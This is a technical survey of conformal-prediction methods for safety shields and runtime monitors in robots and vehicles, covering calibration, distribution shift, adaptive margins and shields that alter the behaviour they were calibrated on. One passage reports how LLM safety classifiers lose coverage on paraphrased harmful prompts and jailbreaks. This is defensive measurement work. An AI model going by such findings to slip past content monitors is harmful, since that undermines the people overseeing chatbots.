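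Most of the shields described earlier are assumed to read the state correctly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with a conformal margin. The margin is a set of states rather than a distance in metres, because the perception network classifies images into a few discrete states and its output is either right or wrong. Calibration makes the set large enough to contain the true state with probability 1 − α. The shield permits only actions that would be acceptable in every state in the set.

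They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network classifies camera images into 15 states, which combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings. The aircraft can go straight, left or right. They used 60% of the 5,500 images for training and 15% for calibration. For the underlying shield, which assumes perfect perception, they computed the exact risk of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps.

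A large prediction set can leave the aircraft with no permitted action. If the set includes positions at both edges of the taxiway, turning left is dangerous in one and turning right in the other. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck and end the run there, although a real aircraft could stop or alert a person. With 95% sets, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's best guess. With 99% and 99.5% sets, failures became rarer still, but the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the best-guess shield.

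The 95% coverage guarantee applies to a single image. If misses were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 successive sets omits the true state would be 79%. Many misses do no harm because the permitted actions are often still safe in the true state. But Scarbro and colleagues don't prove that an action permitted by the conformal shield meets the risk threshold with probability 1 − α. Exchangeability may also fail, because a shielded aircraft would visit positions with different frequencies from those in the calibration images.

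A follow-up, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), instead estimates how often the network produces each label in each true state, with a Clopper–Pearson interval for every rate. These rates don't depend on how often the aircraft visits a state. The shield also uses the history of images and actions, which the conformal shield ignores. It keeps a belief (a probability for each possible true state) and updates it after every action and image. Because the rates are known only to within intervals, the shield has to track a range of beliefs.

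One of their examples has two states and no movement. The belief gives state 1 a probability b between 40% and 60%. The network then outputs a label that appears in state 1 with a probability w₁ between 70% and 90%, and in state 2 with a probability w₂ between 20% and 40%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is

b′ = b · w₁ / (b · w₁ + (1 − b) · w₂)

The probability of being in state 1 is at least 0.28/0.52, or 53.8%, and at most 0.54/0.62, or 87.1%. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lower bound and permits the action only if the required probability of safety, β, is no higher than 53.8%.

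With many states, the exact range of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield uses an envelope, a simpler region that always contains that range. By the theorem, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, at the chosen confidence over the data. Here γ is the smallest probability that an action approved by the perfect-perception shield keeps the system in its safe region for one step. Even with γ = 1 and β = 95%, the bound for 20 steps is only 36%. In the taxiway test with these settings, 66% of runs avoided failure.

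Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 simulations for each setting and reported the value of β with the fewest failures. These are two of their four tasks, the taxiway and a grid with obstacles in which 50 states produce only three different observations:

| What the shield uses | Taxiway: failed | Taxiway: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
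| One belief, error rates taken as exact | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| A sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| Envelope of all possible beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The envelope had fewer failures than the single belief in both tasks, but neither result is safe by ordinary standards. On the taxiway, a quarter of the runs failed and just over half finished. On the obstacle grid, the agent finished only 14% of its runs. In a cart-pole task where each observation almost reveals the state, every shield that could be run completed 97% to 99% of runs, so the envelope brought no benefit. It was also too slow for that task, even though the task has only 82 states.

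They also compared the new shields with the conformal one, using perception data from the 2025 study. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, so it completed 2%. The envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. With the settings that completed the most runs, the conformal shield completed 25% and the single-belief shield 38%. The comparison suggests that ignoring history reduces the number of completed runs, since a set treats an unlikely state the same as a likely one. The envelope shield's failure rate was more than twice as high as the conformal shield's, so the comparison doesn't show that the envelope is safer.

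### Alarm thresholds calibrated on failures

A monitor can also use conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alarm. The calibration set then contains only runs that ended badly, and α limits the share of such runs that the monitor misses.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behavior is only partly known. In the simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm should sound at least 0.25 seconds before that.

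A linear model uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The monitor compares this prediction with examples from earlier simulated flights. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. The threshold comes from the scores of 50 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without a constant alarm is 1/51, or about 2%.

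Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested each monitor on 500 new ones. The share of unsafe flights without a timely alarm stayed below the chosen limit. The monitor also gave fewer false alarms than most of the alternatives, but it didn't outperform a simple rule that checks only the predicted sideways acceleration. The nearest-example method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a rule, which this experiment didn't test.

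The guarantee covers only flights that become unsafe, so it doesn't limit false alarms, and calibration takes many simulations when failures are rare. If 2% of simulated flights become unsafe, collecting 50 of them takes about 2,500 simulations. All the results come from one manoeuvre in a linear simulator. Also, 0.25 seconds leaves a human pilot very little time to react.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calibrates a similar threshold on a real robot arm. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice, and the shield should stop it before the rice spills. Camera images don't show whether the bottle contains rice. Before calibration, a model that used only these images gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues calibrated the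 threshold on 50 spills so that at most about 12% of the pours that would cause a spill would go ahead. With the camera-only model, the shield then blocked any pour with a predicted spill probability above 2%. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the threshold was 24%.

In 50 trials with a full bottle, both versions of the shield allowed 14% of pours, which is consistent with the target given so few trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only version allowed 18% of pours and the version with touch allowed 60%. Calibration corrected the camera-only predictor's miss rate, but the shield then blocked most pours, including harmless ones.

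### Certifying a finished safety filter

When a shield relies on a learned backup policy, the designer also has to know how well that policy works. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply conformal prediction twice. They first set the point at which the backup takes over, and then certify the complete system. ("Safety filter" is the usual term for a shield in control engineering.)

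Their simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle without hitting it, an oncoming vehicle or the edge of the road. The ordinary controller ignores the other vehicles. They trained five backup policies, each with a network that estimates how far from failure the car would stay if that backup took over. The score is the amount by which the network overestimated this safety margin. The calibration set contains 10,000 states. The backup takes over when the estimate for the next state, minus the calibrated correction, is zero or less.

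The ensemble uses all five networks and leaves the ordinary controller in control as long as at least one of their corrected estimates is positive. Otherwise, the car follows the backup with the highest corrected estimate. Choosing the highest estimate weakens the first guarantee, because a network that is badly wrong in the current state may well be the one with the highest estimate. With α at 6% for each network, the union bound allows the chosen estimate to be too high in up to 30% of cases.

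Without a filter, the car had an accident in 46% of 50 runs. With a single backup, the accident rate ranged from 2% for the best to 22% for the worst. With the ensemble, it was 4%. The worst backup also had the largest correction, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best, so caution alone didn't make it safe. Tabbara and colleagues explain that this backup took over too early, in situations it had rarely met in training, and drove badly there.

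The second stage tests the finished system on N new runs from random starting positions and counts the number k that end in an accident. Each run gets a single score, its smallest distance from failure, so the result covers the whole run without dividing α. The result also accounts for weaknesses in the first stage, including the choice among five estimates, because the test runs use the system as deployed. Tabbara and colleagues describe the probability of a safe run by the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit comes from the same distribution, so this stage amounts to computing an ordinary confidence limit from the accident count.

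The ensemble had two accidents in 50 runs, so the 95% upper limit on its accident rate is about 12%. The best single backup had one accident, which gives a limit of about 9%. The experiment therefore can't show which is safer. The certificate also applies only to the exact system tested, so changing a network, a correction or the switching rule requires a new set of runs.

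## How the bounds weaken when the environment changes

Suppose the roof above the first warehouse's short ramp starts to leak, and the wet surface raises the true drop rate from 2% to 8%. The operator tolerates 6%, so the shield should now block the ramp. But all the passes in the log come from the dry months. These are the upper limits that the shield would compute from dry logs of different lengths, each with a drop in 2% of passes and an error allowance of 5%:

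| Dry passes in the log | Clopper–Pearson upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| 2,000 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 2.2% | 3.0% |

With 200 passes, the Hoeffding limit happens to be above the new drop rate, so a shield that uses it blocks the ramp. More old data only narrows the interval around the outdated rate. With 2,000 passes, both limits are below 6%, and either shield permits a ramp with an 8% risk.

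A designer who knew the size of the change could allow for it. The total variation distance between the outcomes on the dry ramp and the wet ramp is six percentage points, so the risk of a pass can rise by at most that much. Over several steps, such changes add up as a simulator's errors do.

### How much coverage a conformal margin can lose

Let D be the total variation distance between the old prediction errors, from which the designer computed the margin, and the new ones. For any fixed margin, the probability that an error stays within it can fall by at most D. If the new case is independent of the calibration set, averaging over calibration sets gives

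coverage after the change ≥ 1 − α − D

The loss in coverage can be as large as D. Suppose the warehouse buys forklifts that turn more sharply, and one prediction error in ten grows from less than the 40 cm margin to more than a metre. D is then ten percentage points, and coverage drops from 95% to 85%. But if every error shrinks, coverage improves even though D can be close to 100%.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a related bound that also holds for dependent cases. They point out that only changes in the errors matter. For example, if the operator repaints the walls, every camera image changes, and the distance between old and new images is close to 100%. But a forklift predictor that ignores the walls still makes the same errors, so its margin keeps its coverage.

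### Weighting the calibration cases

Sometimes the inputs change in frequency while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. In the earlier example, the floor was wet in 4% of cases, and the margin covered 98% of errors on a dry floor but only 23% on a wet one. If a rainy season makes the floor wet in 40% of cases, coverage falls from 95% to 68% (0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 23%), although the forklifts behave as before on each kind of floor.

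Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = probability of condition x in deployment / probability of condition x in the calibration data

A wet case gets a weight of 0.40/0.04 = 10, and a dry one gets 0.60/0.96 = 0.625. When a new case arrives in condition x, calibration case i receives the share

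pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The new case keeps the remaining share of the weight, and its error is treated as infinitely large. The margin is the smallest value such that calibration errors no larger than it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Weighting reduces the amount of useful data. For 1,000 calibration cases, 40 of them wet, a common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 229. With only 100 cases, four of them wet, a new wet case would carry 10/110, or 9.1%, of the total weight. This is more than an α of 5%, so the margin would not be finite. A large weight does less harm if it applies to very few new cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare condition becomes 21 times as common and everything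 else hardly changes. Bounds based on the largest weight are then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. The paper proves a better bound that depends on averages of the weights.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. They created the shift by sampling some conditions more often than others. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary 90% margins covered 90.2% of the unshifted cases on average, but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting with the true ratios raised the shifted coverage to 90.8%, though it varied more from split to split.

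They knew the true ratios because they had designed the shift. An operator has to estimate the ratios, typically by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated ratios to calibrate temporal-logic rules learned from recorded trajectories. It also refines the rules on a small set of trajectories from deployment. Weighting cannot help with a condition that never occurred in the calibration data, because there are no cases of it to weight.

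The estimate can also fail without any obvious sign. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied four models that label the prompts people send to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. Each model represents a prompt internally as a list of between 768 and 4,096 numbers. Leong estimated the ratios from these lists and limited every weight to between 0.1 and 10. The target coverage was 90%. In one test, the incoming prompts changed from harmless ones to paraphrases of harmful ones:

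| Classifier | Coverage before the change | Points lost | Points recovered by weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 91% | 51.5 | 39.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 72.5 | 0.5 |

For DeBERTa, weighting raised coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%, a large gain but still well short of the target. For the other three, it made almost no difference. The program that estimated the ratios could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt practically no chance of appearing in the new data. All 300 calibration weights therefore fell to the lower limit of 0.1, and equal weights have the same effect on the calibration cases as no weights. They also made the effective sample size 300 out of 300, which a designer could easily mistake for a sign that the weighting had worked.

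The perfect separation was at least partly an artefact of describing a few hundred prompts with so many numbers. For Text-Moderation, Leong split prompts from a single source into two random groups. The program still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but it did no better than chance on the rest. On a set of real jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's restrictions), compressing each list to 32 numbers before estimating the ratios raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights of both collapsed again.

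These results are better evidence about estimating ratios than about the coverage a real system would get. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so the mix of labels changed along with the wording. Leong also didn't measure how often the prediction sets contained both labels. Such sets are always correct, but they are useless because they don't distinguish between the labels.

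Barber and colleagues avoid the estimate by choosing the weights in advance, usually so that recent cases count more. They bound the loss of coverage by

(w₁D₁ + … + wₙDₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

where Dᵢ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of errors and the sequence after case i and the new case have swapped places. For independent cases, Dᵢ is at most 2D − D², where D is the distance between the two individual errors.

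Suppose the operator has 900 calibration cases from before a resurfacing of the floor and 100 from after it, and D is 20%. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 32 percentage points. If the latest case has weight 0.96 and each earlier case has 0.96 times the weight of the one after it, the bound is 0.6 points. However, these weights add up to only 24, so the new case, which has weight 1, gets 1/25 of the total and α can't be below 4%. The method also doesn't help with the first cases after the resurfacing, because it has no data on the new floor yet. If the environment hasn't changed, fixed weights keep the full conformal guarantee. On Australian electricity data, they kept coverage near 90% during a long stretch in which the coverage of ordinary margins fell far below that.

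### Widening the margin in advance

A designer who can't estimate the ratios may still believe that the change is small. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, make the margin wide enough for every change up to a chosen size. Their method works with a whole family of distance measures. For total variation distance, a change of size D costs at most D in coverage, so they raise the target by D beforehand. The margin is the

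⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + D)⌉-th smallest calibration error

With 99 calibration errors, an α of 5% and a D of 3%, the bound is the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. The guarantee then holds for every new distribution within D of the old one.

A finite margin requires at least (1 − α + D)/(α − D) calibration cases, which is 49 in this example, compared with 19 without the allowance for change. It also requires D to be smaller than α. If 5% of the errors can grow without limit, no finite margin can guarantee 95% coverage. This requirement is most restrictive when the safety target is strictest. With an α of 0.1%, the designer has to assume that the environment changes by less than 0.1 percentage points.

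Dividing α among the steps of a run would tighten the restriction further. For 20 steps and a total α of 5%, D would have to be below 0.25%. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving each run a single score, as in whole-run calibration.

They tested the method on predictions of robustness for temporal specifications. In one test, a simulated F-16 had to stay at or above 60 feet. They added random noise to a recorded flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. The target coverage was 80%, and they set D to 14.2%, so the margin came from about the 94th percentile of the errors. Over 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs, coverage reached the target with the widened margin but not with the ordinary one. Two other, more conservative versions of the monitor, which bound each part of the specification separately, reached 80%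 even without the widening.

In another test, a simulated robot arm showed a box to a human inspector and had to move slowly when close to them. The box started at a random point in a square 20 cm wide, and the environment change shifted this square by 1 cm along each axis. The distributions of the old and new starting positions are 9.75 percentage points apart, but for the monitor that predicts robustness directly, the estimated distance between the distributions of prediction errors was 5.1 points. Measuring the change in the errors can therefore allow a tighter margin than measuring the change in the environment.

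Zhao and colleagues estimated D from 1,000 simulated runs from each distribution for the aircraft and 800 for the arm. An operator with that many runs from the new environment could calibrate on them directly. Without such runs, the operator can't check the chosen D in advance, and Zhao and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses this kind of monitor in a shield. The monitor computes the lowest robustness over all trajectories within the widened margin, and a negative value triggers a safety override.

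In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to reduce how much the bounds must be widened. They assume that the change shows up in some quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how the prediction errors depend on this quantity. During operation, it produces artificial calibration errors for the current conditions, so the extra margin only has to cover the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

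Their experiments measure this difference by r, the furthest that any error must move to turn one distribution into the other. If no error grows by more than r, adding r to the margin is enough, even if every error grows. This measure always gives a finite margin. But a very rare, very large error can make r enormous while hardly affecting the total variation distance.

In their simulation, a vehicle shares a two-lane corridor with two others, whose paths differ more and more from the calibration data across ten environments. The generative model was trained on five of these environments, and the target was 90% coverage for a whole run. A vehicle that planned its route only once, at the start, frequently violated the safety constraint when it used margins from the original calibration data. With artificial errors but no extra margin, it still sometimes violated the constraint. With the extra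 margin, it almost never did, and coverage reached 90% in all ten environments.

Vehicles that replanned at every step had fewer collisions even where coverage was poor. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the margins are valid.

Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine r without prior knowledge of the change. For a condition without data, they estimate r from the nearest conditions with data. This probably worked well here because four of the five environments missing from the model's training lay between ones it had trained on. A leaking roof in a warehouse that has always been dry is a harder case, because no observed condition resembles it.

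### Correcting the margin after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the kind or size of the change. Their method adjusts the margin during operation according to how often it fails. Let errₜ be 1 if the prediction error at step t exceeds the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The system keeps a working value αₜ, uses it in place of α to compute the current margin from recent errors, and then updates it:

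αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

γ is a step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005 in their experiments. With a target α of 5%, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.475 percentage points, which widens the next margin. Each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.025 points, which narrows the margin slightly. The changes in αₜ cancel if one step in 20 is a miss.

The proof of the long-run bound is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the rule makes the margin infinite, so a miss is impossible and the next update raises αₜ again. If αₜ rises above 1, every step is a miss and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps with M misses gives

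αₜ₊₁ at t = T is α₁ + γ(T · α − M)

Since this value stays in a fixed range however large T becomes, the miss rate M/T has to approach α:

|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If α₁ is also 5% and γ is 0.005, the right-hand side is 191/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 steps. Most of that margin covers the case of too few misses, which does no harm. Because the working value can't fall below −γ, the same equation also gives M ≤ T · α + (α₁ + γ)/γ, so the number of misses can exceed 5% of the steps by at most 11. The derivation uses no probabilities, so the bound holds for every possible sequence of errors.

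However, the bound doesn't limit the risk at any single step. If the floor suddenly becomes wet while αₜ is 5%, the robot could have 11 misses in a row before the margin becomes infinite. After 1,000 steps without a miss, αₜ would have risen to 30%, allowing 64 misses in a row. A system could even meet the long-run target by using an infinite margin at 19 of every 20 steps and no margin at the other.

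A larger γ makes the margin react faster but also makes it unstable. With a γ of 0.05, two misses in a row would take αₜ from 5% to below zero. The margin would then stay infinite for about 18 steps, during which the robot could not safely go near a forklift.

The method also adjusts only to errors that the system observes. The system can compare a forklift's predicted position with its true position a second later. For a safety classifier, as Leong points out, the correct labels typically don't arrive in real time. When a shield blocks the ramp, the system can't observe whether the load would have fallen. This is one of several ways a shield's interventions disturb its calibration. The margin also widens only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss is a fatal collision.

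Gibbs and Candès tested the method on volatility forecasts for 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%, and measured coverage over periods of 500 trading days. With a fixed α, coverage sometimes moved far from the target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks, and on the four they show in detail, chance alone could explain its deviations from 90%. This is a good test of adapting to a changing market, but a forecaster learns the correct answer every day and can continue after an error.

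Their first paper also contains a result on short-term coverage, which assumes that the size of the shift is known, that the data come from a hidden Markov model, and that the predictor is never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) acknowledges that none of these can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. It replaces them with a milder condition on how smoothly the miss rate varies with αₜ, and its method also adapts to changes in the speed of the shift.

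Another weakness is that a miss by one centimetre changes αₜ as much as a miss by a metre. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They replace errₜ in the update by

Lₜ = errₜ · (1 + β · cₜ)

where cₜ is the cost of violating the safety constraint at step t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β sets how much severity counts. The long-run average of Lₜ equals α. In their controller, a violation can happen only at a step where the margin fails, so each violation contributes at least 1 to the sum of the Lₜ, and also at least β times its cost. It follows that violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps in the long run, and that the average cost per step is at most α/β. These bounds assume that the controller always has an action that meets the current constraint, for example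 emergency braking.

In a simulation of an oscillator whose dynamics change, the standard rule allowed ten violations in a period in which the cost-aware rule allowed one. Wu and colleagues also tested the rules on the mountain-car task for 10,000 steps per run:

| Rule and target α | Steps with a violation | Average cost | Task objective (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 10% | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
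| Cost-aware, 10% | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard, 1% | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware, 1% | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware rule was much safer and did slightly worse at the task. But the standard rule with a 1% target did better than the cost-aware rule with a 10% target in every column. In this task, the designer would have gained more from lowering the target than from accounting for severity.

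### Updating the predictor as well

All these methods leave the predictor as it is and compensate for its errors. A shield can also re-estimate the dynamics while it runs. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do this for robots whose friction, mass, damping, inertia and gravity vary without the robot being able to measure them. Their predictor is a weighted sum of functions:

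predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ · gₖ(s, a)

Neural networks learn the functions g in advance from data collected under many dynamics. During operation, the program only recomputes the coefficients b, using least squares on recent transitions. This is fast and lets the predictor respond to lower friction without retraining.

The policy acts freely when far from obstacles. Closer to them, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. It then subtracts a margin from each predicted safety value, which it sets by adaptive conformal prediction with a 2% target. If some actions still have a positive value, it picks one of the best. If none do, it takes the sampled action with the highest value.

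Their theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

α + u(1 − α)

where u covers the remaining risk when the prediction stays within its margin but no sampled action is safe. With an α of 2% and a u of 5%, the bound is 6.9%. The theorem doesn't limit u, which depends on the environment and on the actions that the policy proposes. The bound is therefore informative only if the designer has another reason to believe that safe actions will almost always be available.

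Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on two simulated robots with four tasks each, such as reaching a goal among obstacles or pushing an object. During training, they drew the hidden parameters from the range 0.3 to 1.7. For the final tests, they used values outside that range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and added more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from unsafe actions, which kept violations low and rewards high. Two of the competing methods, CPO and Saute, were also safe but earned less, even though all the competitors received the true parameters as input. The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer than with the unshielded base method.

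With only three random seeds and 100 test episodes per policy, these results provide little evidence about rare failures. The parameters also stayed constant within each episode, so the shield was not tested on changes such as a floor becoming slippery mid-run. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the predictor's training data cover extreme dynamics poorly, because people may keep relying on a probability bound that no longer holds.

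## When the shield's interventions change the behaviour it was calibrated on

A leaking roof changes the warehouse whether or not the robot has a shield, but a shield can also cause changes itself. Suppose the operator recorded forklift paths while the robot drove straight down the aisles and never gave way, so the drivers kept clear of it. The operator computes the 40 cm margin from these recordings and switches on the shield, which stops the robot whenever a forklift might come too close. The drivers soon notice that the robot yields and start cutting in front of it. The recordings contain no such manoeuvres, so the margin may no longer cover 95% of the errors. The operator could compute a new margin from new recordings, but the robot would then behave differently again, and the drivers might too.

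Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this "endogenous distribution shift" and measured it in simulation. Their vehicles cross an open area while predicting and avoiding each other. One method calibrates the margins once, on 1,000 runs. The other spreads the same number of runs over four rounds. In each round, the vehicles drive with the current margins, and the new runs determine the next ones. A third version also retrains the predictor in every round. The target miss rate was 15% with two vehicles, only one of which used margins, and 10% with three vehicles that all used them:

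| Vehicles and method | Missed predictions | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two, calibrated in rounds | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, calibrated and retrained in rounds | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, calibrated in rounds | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, calibrated and retrained in rounds | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

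With three vehicles, prediction errors exceeded the margins from a single calibration 40.4% of the time, four times the target rate. With two vehicles, the miss rate was only 0.3%, but the margins were so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other and never reached their goals. The 0.3% is weaker evidence of a shift in behaviour than the 40.4%, because Binny and Dixit calibrated on the largest error in each run but counted misses over individual predictions. With that method, a miss rate well below the target would be normal even if the vehicles' behaviour had not changed.

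The calibration rounds provably settle on stable margins if a change in the margins always leads to a smaller change at the next calibration. The safety guarantee applies only to these stable margins. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins had almost stopped changing after four rounds, but they started to change again when the process continued. A designer who stops the first time the margins barely change could be relying on margins that are not stable.

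### A filter that makes a safe system unsafe

Other people aren't necessary for this problem. A shield that makes a robot act differently also takes it into situations where its own model may be worse. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct a case in which a correctly calibrated margin turns a perfectly safe system into one that always fails. (A CBF, or control barrier function, measures the distance from danger, and the filter prevents it from falling too fast.)

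A simple example is a robot that starts up to one metre from a ledge. Its distance from the ledge is x, and it receives a speed command u. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x) · u, so the model predicts the wrong direction. The ordinary controller always commands u = −0.3. The model predicts that this moves the robot towards the ledge, but the robot actually moves away, so every run is safe.

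Over runs of two seconds, the model's error stays below about 1.34 in 90% of cases, so the designer uses 1.34 as the margin. The filter classifies the command −0.3 as dangerous and replaces it with one between about 0.84 and 1.34. The replacement drives the robot over the ledge in every run, although it should move the robot away from the ledge even if the model is off by the full margin. The size of the model's error is (2 + x) · |u|, so it grows with the strength of the command. The calibration runs contained only gentle commands, and the filter's stronger commands cause an error of at least 2.5, almost twice the margin.

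Few real models get the direction wrong. But emergency manoeuvres are usually stronger than those in ordinary driving, and a calibration set from ordinary driving contains few of them.

### Changing the policy in small steps

If the policy changes only a little, the errors may also change only a little, and the designer can add an allowance for this to the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, prove a guarantee on this basis. Their planner chooses a sequence of commands in advance and keeps its distance from the predicted paths of other agents. Each update has three steps:

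1. Run the current plan many times and record how the other agents move.
2. Compute q, the margin that covers the largest prediction error of a run with probability at least 1 − α, at confidence level 1 − δ.
3. Choose a new plan and a new margin r for which r ≥ q + β · d.

Here d is the largest difference between the old and new commands at any moment. The constant β bounds how far another agent's path can shift per unit change in the commands. Every path therefore shifts by at most β · d, and no prediction error can grow by more than that. Since q bounds the old errors, q + β · d bounds the new ones with the same probability.

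The third step is circular, because the new plan depends on r and r depends on the new plan. A program can search for the smallest r that satisfies the condition. If the designer also knows how strongly the plan responds to the margin, there is a formula. Let κ be the largest possible growth of the errors per centimetre of change in the margin. The condition becomes

r ≥ q + κ · |r − r_old|

and for κ < 1 its smallest solution is

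r = (q + κ · r_old) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old

r = (q − κ · r_old) / (1 − κ) if q > r_old

Suppose the warehouse robot starts with a cautious margin of 100 cm, the recordings give a q of 40 cm, and κ is 0.5. An operator who adopted 40 cm directly would change the margin by 60 cm. The errors could then grow by 30 cm, to 70 cm, and exceed the new margin. The formula instead gives 60 cm, a change of 40 cm, so the errors can grow by at most 20 cm and the new margin still covers them. If the next recordings also give a q of 40 cm, the margin can shrink to about 47 cm. If the drivers have become bolder and q is 70 cm, the margin must widen to 80 cm.

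If κ is 1 or more, widening the margin could increase the errors as fast as the margin, and the formula no longer works. The proof that the margins converge needs κ to be below 1/3. The designer also has to start with a margin known to be safe, and the planner has to find a plan that respects each new margin.

The hardest assumption to justify is that small changes in the plan cause only small changes in other agents' paths. A pedestrian at a kerb either waits or steps out, and a slight change in the car's speed can decide which. There may then be no useful value of β. In their 2026 extension to safety filters, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that their theoretical value for β grows exponentially with the length of the run. An operator can estimate β from data, but then the guarantee depends on that estimate too.

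The planning method was tested on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, a reaction the predictor ignores. Each update used 1,000 runs, with a target coverage of 90% and a confidence level of 95%. With the allowance for policy changes, coverage stayed at the target while the margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78. Without the allowance, recalibrating every round gave near-zero coverage in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only after the margin had settled. Margins from a single calibration were about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to near zero. The smaller margins let the car follow a path that scored better on the planning objective, so keeping coverage valid reduced performance. The confidence level applies to each update separately. With a 5% chance of error at each of 20 updates, the union bound on the chance of at least one error is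 100%, so these settings don't guarantee that all the margins are valid.

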